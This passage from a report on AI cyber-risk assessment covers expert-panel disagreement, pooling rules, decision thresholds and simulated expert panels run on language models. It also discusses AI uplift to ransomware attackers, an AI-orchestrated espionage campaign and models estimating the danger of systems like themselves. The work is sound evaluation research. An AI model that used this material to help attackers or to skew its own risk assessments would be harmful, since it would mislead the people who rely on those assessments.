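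The written comments show that many of these disputes were about definitions. For example, one flaw let an attacker take over a computer through a malicious PDF. About 60% of the raters called this a local attack, because the error is in software on the victim's machine, and 40% called it a network attack, because the file arrives over the internet. Both groups understood how the flaw worked but disagreed about which term applied. The official documents classify it as local, but about 30% of the participants had never read them.

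More experience with CVSS did not make raters more accurate. Raters who consulted the documents while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered questions about the documents. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the differences. An earlier study had found that experience helps, so the question isn't settled. Still, a clear definition of "hardened" would probably help a panel judge whether a target meets it more than additional experience would.

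The choice of statistic also changed how much agreement there seemed to be. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, where 0 and 1 mean the same as for alpha. On one flaw, about 70% of raters chose "network" and 30% "local", and the coefficient was 0.33. On another, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% "adjacent network", and the coefficient was 0.75. The raters were no more united on the second flaw, but its coefficient was higher because "network" and "adjacent network" are neighbors on the scale and the formula treated disagreement between them as small.

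Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of the original flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed. 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not all become stricter or more lenient. The changes also do not seem to come from a few careless people. If every rating had an independent 43% chance of changing, about 68% of participants would have changed at least one of their two ratings, which matches the observed share.

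This probably overstates how unreliable such ratings usually are. The researchers had deliberately picked flaws that caused more disagreement in the first survey, and a score that rises from 6.9 to 7.0 changes band from Medium to High. A panel judging whether a model is above or below a threshold faces the same problem, because a tiny change of mind near the threshold reverses the verdict. Giving a probability or a plausible range instead would show that little had changed.

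### Four causes and their remedies

Experts can disagree because they read the question differently, have different evidence or picture the attacker differently. They can also disagree because of noise, which is variation in judgment with no stable reason behind it. Each cause has its own remedy, so the organizers need to identify the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
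| Meaning | Estimates move sharply after a clarification | "Local" and "network" attacks in CVSS | Define the term and ask again |
| Evidence | One expert cites a fact the others don't know | Figures on who sells access to hacked companies | Check the fact and add it to the evidence file |
| Model of the attacker | Experts accept the same definitions and facts but still differ | The pilot's groups A and B | Split the question or run an uplift study; until then, report both views |
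| Noise | An expert answers the same question differently later | CVSS ratings after nine months | Repeat questions and average over more experts |

It makes sense to check first whether experts interpret the question differently, because this can look like any other kind of disagreement. Organizers can ask each expert to restate the question and describe the attacker and the defenses. They can then ask what fact would move the expert's estimate by ten points. If a colleague can supply that fact, the disagreement is about evidence. One example from the ransomware panel is the claim that the top eight access brokers, who sell ways into hacked companies, account for 80% of all listings. If ransomware attacks are similarly concentrated among a few gangs, helping the weaker gangs may not add many attacks. The organizers could check the 80% figure and send it to all the experts.

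If no available fact would settle the disagreement, the experts probably have different models of the attacker. More discussion may still clarify their reasons, and the organizers can use the remaining disagreement to decide what to test next.

Organizers can measure noise, the variation in one expert's answers to the same question, only by asking that question twice, preferably weeks apart and with the questions in a different order. Suppose the experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 14 points, and one expert's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 8. Noise then accounts for about a third of the variance (64 of 196), so most of the disagreement has another cause. Removing all the noise would reduce the standard deviation among experts only to 11.5 points.

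Experts can also work backwards from the verdict they want. One CVSS participant thought the score for a minor weakness was too high, and admitted choosing "physical" access arbitrarily to lower it. An expert who finds a risk model's total implausible could likewise adjust the probability of a single step. Experts would then seem to disagree about that step when they actually disagree about the total. Asking them for an overall estimate as well would help reveal this.

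### When agreement is a warning sign

Close agreement is reassuring only if the experts reached it independently. A shared mistaken assumption moves all their estimates in the same direction, which makes the average less accurate without widening the spread. In the example below, each of nine experts has a typical error of 15 points, and the correlation measures how much their errors have in common.

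| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation the organizers see | Typical error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 10.6 points | 11.2 points |
| 0.8 | 6.7 points | 13.6 points |

The panel in the bottom row appears to agree more than twice as closely as the one in the top row, but its average is almost three times as far from the truth. An organizer who saw only the estimates would trust the less accurate panel. The risk of such misleading agreement is high for AI and cyberattacks because the experts read the same few system cards and often know one another.

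Agreement is also suspect when experts match each other more closely than they match their own earlier answers. People whose answers vary by 8 points when they repeat a question should not repeatedly come within 1 point of each other if they are answering independently. In the pilot, the two remaining members of group B gave identical final answers on four of the five tasks. They may have really agreed, since their first estimates were never more than 3 points apart. But they had talked before giving their final answers, so organizers should not treat those answers as two independent judgments.

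Written reasons can show that experts reached the same estimate on different grounds. In group A, two experts ended at 60% on the fourth task, one because they thought the puzzle had realistic constraints and the other because they were impressed by a solution they did not fully understand. Evidence that the puzzle was unrealistic would give the first expert a clear reason to lower their estimate, but the second might not change theirs. If two experts give the same reason in nearly the same words, one may have taken it from the other.

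Organizers can check whether discussion created the panel's agreement by keeping two or three experts out of the discussion. These experts would receive the same evidence file and any clarifications of the question, but not the other members' estimates or arguments. If their answers match the panel's, the discussion probably did not create the agreement, although everyone may still share a mistake that comes from the file.

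## Combining estimates into one verdict

After the final round, a nine-person panel's estimates must be combined into one answer for a company deciding whether to release a model. Pooling means combining the estimates by a stated mathematical rule. When the panel is small and divided, the choice of rule can reverse the verdict.

### Four pooling rules

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. For n experts who give probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

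mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

The median is the middle estimate in order of size, or the point halfway between the two middle estimates if the number of experts is even.

The log-odds mean uses odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and 20% to odds of 0.25. The organizers take the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, average the logarithms and convert the result back:

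L = [ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ ÷ (1 − pₙ))] ÷ n

pooled probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

Statisticians also call this logarithmic pooling, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence.

In a weighted pool, some experts' estimates count more than others'. The organizers multiply each expert's probability by that expert's weight and add the results, using weights that sum to 1. They can weight log-odds in the same way. The weights might come from Cooke's calibration scores.

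The arithmetic mean and the log-odds mean are similar when all the estimates are fairly close to 50%, but can be far apart when one is close to 0% or 100%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who answers 0.1% and another who answers 50%. Their log-odds mean is about 3%, whereas their arithmetic mean is 25%.

Each rule therefore gives extreme experts a different kind of influence. On a nine-person panel, an expert who answers more than 90% pushes the mean above 10% whatever the other eight answer. Under the log-odds mean, a single answer near zero can sharply lower the result. If eight experts answer 20% and the ninth answers one in a million, the result is about 6%, and if the ninth answers exactly 0%, it is 0%. Organizers who use this rule should set limits in advance, for example by counting anything below 1% as 1%.

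### What each rule assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of many pooling rules gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 55%. A cyber panel is similar if one expert has the right picture of how criminals work and nobody knows which expert that is.

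The mean, the median and the log-odds mean do not add together evidence that experts hold separately. Suppose two experts both start with a 20% probability that a model meets a capability threshold. One then sees only a browser test result, the other sees only a cyber range result, and each moves to 50%. Each result has multiplied the odds by 4, from 0.25 to 1. If the two results are independent, someone who knew both would have odds of 4, or 80%. All three ways of combining the estimates give 50%.

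The log-odds mean is exact in some special cases, including one in which two errors cancel out. Suppose two experts start from even odds and each has independent evidence that justifies odds of 4, but both overconfidently report 16. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, which is also what the log-odds mean gives.

Using the median requires no assumption about where the evidence came from. It works well as long as fewer than half of the experts are badly wrong in the same direction, so it protects well against an expert occasionally misreading a question. However, it ignores how far the other estimates are from the middle.

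Members of a real panel share an evidence file but bring different experience, so their evidence only partly overlaps. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources with one shared observation and one private observation each, and found that no fixed multiplier applied to the log-odds was right every time. They also compared the rules by simulating bets based on each one. When the evidence was independent, betting by the mean produced a growth rate about a fifth below the best achievable. When the estimates described alternative cases, the log-odds mean did almost as well as the mean, but multiplying the odds lost money. For a panel that has read the same few system cards, wrongly treating the experts as independent is probably more dangerous than wrongly averaging their estimates.

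### Evidence on accuracy

The best-known evidence for the log-odds mean comes from geopolitical forecasts. In a 2014 study, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 questions that more than 1,300 people had answered, and the log-odds mean beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites this study to support its statement that the rule performs very well on real data.

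The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the arithmetic mean. It considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the log-odds mean is about 3.2%. If one of the two experts is right, 5.5% is the better answer. The geopolitical result may also be weaker evidence about pooling than it seems, because the log-odds mean usually gives more extreme answers than the arithmetic mean, which helps whenever forecasters are too cautious.

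A newer comparison, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found little difference between the two rules and a large benefit from weights. It used forecasts of real events by 70 AI forecasters. The researchers formed 1,121 pairs and checked how often a pair's combined forecast was at least as accurate as that of the best single forecaster in its group, which was never a member of the pair.

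| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best single forecaster | Pairs more accurate than, or level with, both members |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Weighted sum, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Weighted log-odds, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Larger combinations did not consistently help. With learned weights on the probabilities, at least one pair matched the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. The figure was 12 groups for sets of three, and 11 for sets of four and for sets of five.

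These results do not transfer easily to a panel of security experts. Peng and colleagues had more than 1,000 shared questions in every group and used half of them to learn the weights, whereas a cyber panel would probably have a dozen seed questions at most. Their weights also did not have to sum to 1, so the fitting could scale forecasts up or down as well as favor some forecasters over others. Nobody has compared pooling rules on experts' judgments of AI cyber risk.

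### The malware pilot's fourth task

The five final estimates for the fourth task in SaferAI's malware pilot were 60%, 55%, 60%, 33% and 33%. The pilot had no cutoff for action, but if a company had decided to add safeguards when the panel put the criminals' chance of success at 50% or more, it would have added them using the median estimate (55%) but not the mean (48.2%).

| Rule | Calculation | Result | At least 50%? |
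|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 241 ÷ 5 | 48.2% | No |
| Log-odds mean | L = (0.405 + 0.201 + 0.405 − 0.708 − 0.708) ÷ 5 = −0.081 | 48.0% | No |
| Median | 33, 33, **55**, 60, 60 | 55% | Yes |

Different weights could produce either answer, and either set would be easy to defend after the fact. Counting each member of the more worried discussion group twice would raise the mean to 52%. Giving the two groups equal weight, on the grounds that people who talked to each other are not independent, would lower it to 45.7%.

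On a divided panel, the median can depend on one person, despite its reputation for stability. The expert who finished at 55% had started at 40%. If that expert had stayed at 40% and the other final estimates had been the same, the median would have been 40%, while the mean would have fallen only to 45.2%.

No expert gave an estimate close to the average of 48%. The nearest was almost 7 points higher, and the two low estimates were 15 points lower. The average is still a reasonable number to bet on for someone who trusts all five experts equally, but it would be wrong to describe it as the panel's opinion.

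Organizers therefore need to fix the rule, any weights and any limits on extreme answers before they see any estimates. Otherwise, anyone who wants a particular verdict can look for a rule that produces it. Organizers should also report how the experts' answers split alongside the result. If three experts answered 55–60% and two answered 33%, readers can then see that the verdict was close and why a different rule would have changed it.

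### Pooling a whole risk model

Pooling was harder for SaferAI's ransomware panel, because each expert gave a best guess and a range for ten different factors. Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws, and kept each expert's answers together throughout instead of averaging them factor by factor.

They began by turning each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, they used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100% and can lean to either side. For quantities, such as the number of attacks, they used the PERT distribution, a related curve with a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b. They chose a and b to fit the expert's range and stated confidence. The mean of the curve is:

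mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If an expert's most likely value is 200 attempts a year, with fitted limits of 50 and 900, the mean is about 292. Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, so multiplying best guesses together would ignore the long upper tail of such distributions.

The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. Pick one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
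2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values through the risk model to get a figure for annual harm.

The collected results form a mixture, which is the equal-weight average of the experts' distributions. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that such pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling emphasizes the region where forecasters agree. If half the panel expects little damage and half expects a lot, the mixture can have two peaks, so the division remains visible.

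Drawing all the factors from one expert preserves the correlation between that expert's answers. Someone who expects AI to help criminals a lot will probably give high figures for the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. In this invented example, one expert's figures are three times the other's throughout:

| | Expert X | Expert Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 6,000 |
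| Chance of success | 5% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Annual harm | $20 million | $540 million |

Sampling by expert gives $20 million half the time and $540 million the other half, for an average of $280 million. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each factor, three-quarters of the draws would mix the two experts' figures into a scenario neither believes in. The average would fall to $160 million, and the chance of harm above $500 million would drop from 50% to 12.5%.

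Even within one expert's answers, multiplying uncertain factors produces a long upper tail. Suppose harm is the product of four independent factors, each equally likely to be half its average value or one and a half times it. Average harm is the same as if every factor took its average value, but in 69% of draws the harm is at most 56% of that average. In 6% of draws all four factors are high and the harm is about five times the average, and these draws account for almost a third of the expected harm. The tail in the human experts' results grew heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

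The real tail is probably even heavier, partly because the formula treats the factors as independent. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge in their methodology paper that they asked experts about their uncertainty over average values, which leaves out much of the danger from a rare, enormous attack. They recommend modeling such attacks separately. Because a few extreme draws largely determine the average, a decision-maker may find the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount more useful.

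### From a probability to a decision

To decide whether to restrict a model, a company needs more than a pooled probability that the model meets the threshold. It also has to weigh the harm of restricting a model that does not meet the threshold (a false alarm) against the harm of failing to restrict one that does (a miss), and the two are rarely equal.

Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the model meets the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), and not acting has an expected cost of 9 × p. Acting is cheaper when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%. In general:

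act if p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Tammet and colleagues apply the same calculation to the decision to send an AI system's answer to a human reviewer. They also prove that with two estimates, the mean and the log-odds mean always fall on the same side of 50%. They can fall on opposite sides of a 10% cutoff, so the choice of pooling rule matters more there. If eight experts give a 5% probability that a model meets the threshold and a ninth gives 60%, the mean is 11.1%, the log-odds mean is 7.1% and the median is 5%. With a 10% cutoff, only a company using the mean would act, and it would do so because of one expert.

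That favors the mean if the dissenter may know something the others don't, but counts against it if the dissenter may have misread the question. The mean seems the better default when missing a real threat would do serious harm, because one expert's serious warning still affects the result even if the majority disagrees. The organizers can address misreadings by asking the dissenter to explain the answer before they calculate anything.

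The organizers also have to pool the right quantity. The pilot's experts estimated a success rate, but the cost formula uses the probability that a statement is true. On the fourth task, three of the five experts believed the statement "the criminals would succeed at least half the time". Weighting all five equally and ignoring their uncertainty about their own figures gives the statement a 60% probability. That is far above 10%, so the company should act, even though the mean success rate of 48.2% was below the 50% cutoff. Comparing an average with a cutoff ignores the possibility that the higher estimates are right. The simulation avoids this error because the organizers can count how many draws exceed the cutoff.

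### The logic of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI tightened its security around GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical capability. This rule can be understood as a low probability cutoff. A company that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should take precautions when the probability of danger is 11%, well before it believes the model is dangerous.

The reduction in losses can be large even if most of the alarms are false. Suppose a well-calibrated panel gives each of 20 models a 15% probability of meeting the threshold. About three will meet it. Restricting all 20 produces 17 false alarms, for a loss of 17 units, while restricting none produces three misses, for a loss of 27. Such a rule also lets a company act within hours, when the evidence is still limited, and reverse the decision later.

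The rule leads to 17 unnecessary restrictions, which may delay useful products and keep good tools from defenders. Outsiders who see repeated alarms come to nothing may also stop taking them seriously, even though the alarms were justified. The phrase itself conveys little, since it is equally true at 11% and at 90%. Taken literally, it would apply to nearly every model, because hardly anyone can rule out a dangerous ability completely. The rule works only with a number attached, and OpenAI did not publish one.

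A company can use different cutoffs for different precautions, since some false alarms cost much less than others. The ratios below are invented.

| Precaution | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor internal use more closely for a month | 99 | 1% |
| Release only to vetted users | 9 | 10% |
| Do not release | 1.5 | 40% |

With a scale like this, a first estimate of 15% would justify monitoring and a limited release, and a later estimate of 50% would justify withholding the model.

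The ratios are value judgments, so security experts have no special authority over them. The developer also has a reason to set them too low, because it bears most of the cost of a false alarm through lost sales, while much of the harm from a miss falls on hospitals and companies it has never dealt with. If a developer counted only a third of the damage in the example above, its ratio would fall from 9 to 3 and its cutoff would rise from 10% to 25%. This is a good reason to let a regulator set the limit. Murray and colleagues point to American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A similar limit on expected cyber damage is harder to apply, because SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of the total and nobody has a reliable figure for the rest.

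### Scoring rules without a panel

A company could avoid pooling by scoring a model's separate abilities and applying a formula to the scores. The invented model below has scores out of 10, and the company considers a result of 7 or more dangerous.

| Ability | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | 9 | 25% |
| Writing exploits | 9 | 25% |
| Gaining initial access | 6 | 20% |
| Moving through a network | 7 | 20% |
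| Evading detection | 2 | 10% |

| Formula | Result | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: take the lowest score | 2 | No |
| Weighted sum | 7.3 | Yes |
| Any single trigger: take the highest score | 9 | Yes |

The weakest-link formula suits an attack in which the model has to do everything itself, because failure at one essential step stops the attack. It is misleading when people can do the steps the model can't. A criminal group that already knows how to avoid detection would get a lot of help from this model, and the score of 2 would not reflect that.

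A single trigger suits abilities that are dangerous alone. For example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software is a serious concern even if it cannot move through a network. This formula raises the most alarms, but it can still miss a dangerous combination. A model that scores 6 for every ability would raise no alarm under any of the three formulas, although it might be able to complete an entire attack. In arguing for risk models, Murray and colleagues similarly note that an ability that is harmless alone can become a concern when combined with another.

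The weighted sum uses all the scores, but it lets strengths offset weaknesses, which may not happen in a real attack. For example, excellent exploit writing is little use to an attacker who never reaches the target. The result also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the same model would score 6.6 and pass.

These formulas take little time or money to apply, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But as with OpenAI's biology thresholds, somebody still has to judge where the danger level lies. Here they also have to judge which abilities to include and how to weight them. A sensible compromise would be to use a single trigger for immediate, reversible precautions and convene a panel for the final verdict. A false alarm would lead to a few weeks of extra security, and the panel would have time to consider how the abilities work together.

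### Publishing the range and the dissent

Critics of quantitative risk assessment object that a single number leaves out too much. Readers who see only a figure of 48% cannot tell that the experts formed two camps, which criminals they had in mind or how little time they had. The figure also looks more precise than it is.

The objection is right about a number published alone, but verbal verdicts have the same defect and are harder to check against later events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modelers have to explain why. Murray and colleagues also argue that specific figures help experts find where they disagree, such as on a single factor in a long chain.

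A company can keep these advantages and answer most of the objection by publishing the verdict with its range and its dissent. For the pilot's fourth task, it would be enough to report that the mean estimate was 48%, individual estimates ran from 33% to 60%, three of the five experts were above 50%, and the median would have been 55%. The company could add each camp's main reason in two more sentences. If the experts also gave ranges for their estimates, the company should include the spread of the whole mixture, because the range of best guesses leaves out each expert's uncertainty.

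The published reasons should give dissent the most space when the verdict depends on it. For the panel with eight estimates of 5% and one of 60%, they should include the ninth expert's argument, the majority's reply and the test result that would change either side's mind.

Some readers will still quote only the verdict, and a developer's press office may encourage them to. Including the vote split in the same sentence makes this harder. For example, "above the threshold, by five votes to four" is almost as short as "above the threshold" but much less likely to be mistaken for a consensus.

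## Panels of simulated experts run on language models

SaferAI recruited enough human experts for only one of its nine attack scenarios, ransomware against a small company. Covering all nine would have required thousands of estimates, and Murray and colleagues estimated that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills. SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. A simulated expert is a language model that receives much the same briefing as a human panelist, plus a persona, a short description of a fictional specialist whose viewpoint it should adopt. The model returns an estimate with reasons.

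SaferAI's broader findings depend heavily on these simulations. According to its risk models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but human panelists estimated the effect of AI in only one.

### SaferAI's procedure and Scalable Delphi

SaferAI ran five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt contained a persona, the baseline value and the hardest benchmark task that the hypothetical AI could solve. SaferAI instructed the model to break the task into steps and judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and give a final answer. Murray and colleagues tried a second round, but it did not noticeably improve the estimates, so they used only one. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

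Before relying on the method, the researchers tested whether the model could read a description of a Cybench task and predict how long the task had taken humans. They also checked whether its estimates rose with task difficulty, whether they moved in the right direction when the attacker or the defenses became stronger, and how these trends compared with those in estimates from human groups.

Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi method keeps the rounds of a Delphi study. A language model plays five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate and a written reason. The model also plays a mediator, which summarizes the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to anyone. The personas then revise or confirm their estimates,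 and the organizers take the mean or median.

Repeating the ransomware study with simulated experts took about 11 minutes on each of two models and cost $11 on GPT-5.1 and $76 on Claude Opus 4.1. A human study of the same scenario takes weeks or months of work by highly skilled experts.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on counts

SaferAI compared simulated and human estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. For probabilities, such as the chance of getting into the network, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the risk model multiplies its factors. If a simulated panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 40% below the human panel's, its estimate of annual harm would be 22% of the human panel's,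 even if the panels agreed on every probability.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another. Unlike the human experts' uncertainty, theirs did not grow steadily with the AI's ability. They often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges even when the baseline range had a long upper tail, which can make AI appear to reduce risk. The earlier PERT example, used as a baseline, has limits of 50 and 900 attempts per year, a most likely value of 200 and a mean of 292. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little might give limits of 150 and 290 and a most likely value of 220, for a mean of 220. The mean would then be 25% lower than the baseline, even though the most likely value is 10% higher.

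Murray and colleagues think this effect helps explain why expected harm fell below the baseline in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts also argued that current AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. The espionage result looks doubtful because the same report cites Anthropic's 2025 account of an espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, though one campaign doesn't show that AI helps the best state hackers on average.

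The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task. This is inconsistent, because under the prompt such an AI could also solve all the easier ones. The estimates may have depended on how closely each task resembled the attack step, or SaferAI may have ranked some tasks wrongly. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give estimates that rose steadily with task difficulty.

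Lorenz and Fritz's panels show how much the counts depend on the base model, the language model that plays the experts. The table gives the final medians for the most capable hypothetical AI in the ransomware study.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product of the medians) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

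The Opus panel's total is 13 times the human panel's and 19 times the GPT-5.1 panel's. The written reasons don't explain the gap, because both simulated panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on another Claude model, had instead given counts well below the human ones. The two teams used different prompts, so the base model may not explain the whole difference. An organizer who had run only one of these panels would not have seen how much the answer could vary.

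### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody knows the number of future ransomware attacks, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked for the hidden score. They did this for the benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, agents must write working demonstrations of 1,507 vulnerabilities.

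Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents. Memorization does not seem to explain this accuracy. When asked to recall Cybench scores without any other results to work from, the models had average errors of 18.9 points (GPT-5.1) and 13.4 points (Opus 4.1).

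Part of the panels' correlation on BountyBench comes from the easy pattern that agents are much better at patching flaws than at detecting them. Because of this pattern, the average score for each type of task already has a correlation of 0.79 with the results. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. They contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. If they were treated as 90% ranges, they would miss the true score two to six times as often as expected. A risk model built on such ranges would give too little weight to extreme outcomes.

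The benchmark test also left out the mediated feedback and revision that make the method a Delphi. The five personas answered only once, so the high correlations don't show whether feedback helps.

The most important limitation is that the panel could interpolate between other agents' scores. One simulated expert reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stronger than o3-mini, so it would probably score around 30%. A panel estimating the risk of real attacks has no list of success rates for criminals using similar models. Even on CyberGym, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer about to release its strongest model has the same problem. Even if the panel predicted scores more accurately, someone would still have to judge what a score means for an attack on a real company.

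### Agreement with human experts

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's malware pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of human group A by an average of 5.0 points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from group B by at least 11.6 points. This shows only that GPT-5.1 resembled one of two small groups that disagreed, not that a simulated panel is as good as a human one. The groups cannot both be right, and Murray and colleagues had no real-world success rate to check them against.

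The Opus panel differed from group A by 12.8 points, and its risk estimates were generally higher. SaferAI's earlier simulations had instead resembled the more conservative human experts. A simulated panel can therefore be close to either group of human experts, depending on the base model and the prompts. An organizer who chooses the model after seeing the results could pick one that gives the verdict they want, so the model needs to be fixed in advance, like the pooling rule.

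Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable comparison in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They surveyed six people who worked in security operations centers, the teams that watch for attacks on an organization's network, then put the same questions to six language models with personas based on the participants. The models' answers rarely matched the humans' and varied less. However, the models were old, and one had only 3 billion parameters. The survey also asked about AI use and performance in the respondents' own workplaces, which a model could only guess. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence about how well current models estimate probabilities from a detailed briefing.

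*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom were concerned about the lack of evidence for simulated panels. The paper, whose authors include SaferAI staff, finds the simulated estimates coherent and plausible in direction but says researchers still need to show they are accurate in absolute terms. The models tested so far date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well forecast better, but agreement with the same nine or five people would not prove it.

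### Why personas add little diversity

In the ransomware study, different personas on the same base model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different base models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between base models was still 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical forecasters, the panel's estimates changed by an average of only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

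This is not surprising, because a simulated defender and a simulated malware analyst draw on the same training data, whereas a human defender has seen attacks that a human analyst has not. The persona changes a few lines of the prompt and affects how the answers sound. GPT-5.1 referred to its supposed role or background in 19% of its written reasons, while the human experts never did.

Telling a model to produce more varied people doesn't solve the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested such an instruction on opinion surveys and reports that the simulated public remained far less varied than real people. Supporters of the same party became even more alike than when the personas had only demographic descriptions.

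The effect on a panel's value can be large. If n panelists have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth about 1.2 independent experts.

Using several base models should help more, but different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

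Models from different families can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models in one set. At that level, five models would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Organizers would do better to compare candidate models' errors on seed questions than to choose models by developer.

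A developer may hesitate to send confidential test results to a competitor's model. It could instead run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Two of these, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted benchmark scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

### Models judging their own kind

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define the ability of current AI, then used the same model to estimate how much an AI of that ability would help attackers. The prompts described a hypothetical AI, but the model was in effect estimating the danger of something about as capable as itself. Jackson and colleagues call this epistemic circularity, because the estimating tool has the same origins as the system being assessed. A gap in the training data could leave a model unable to carry out some attack and also cause it to underestimate the attack's importance.

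Models also predict their own abilities poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most models' predictions distinguished to some extent between tasks they could and could not do.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each job had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. Some models became more selective after seeing their own failures, and their profits rose. But all of them still predicted success more than half the time. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

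Later studies found the same overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that had finished their tasks predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), every model chose to answer more of the 490 math problems than it could solve.

SaferAI's simulated experts put the total risk well below the human panel's estimate, although an overconfident model might be expected to exaggerate how much it could help criminals. A model's errors in predicting its own success on a programming task evidently differ from its errors in predicting how many criminals will start using AI, so organizers can't correct for self-assessment errors by lowering every estimate.

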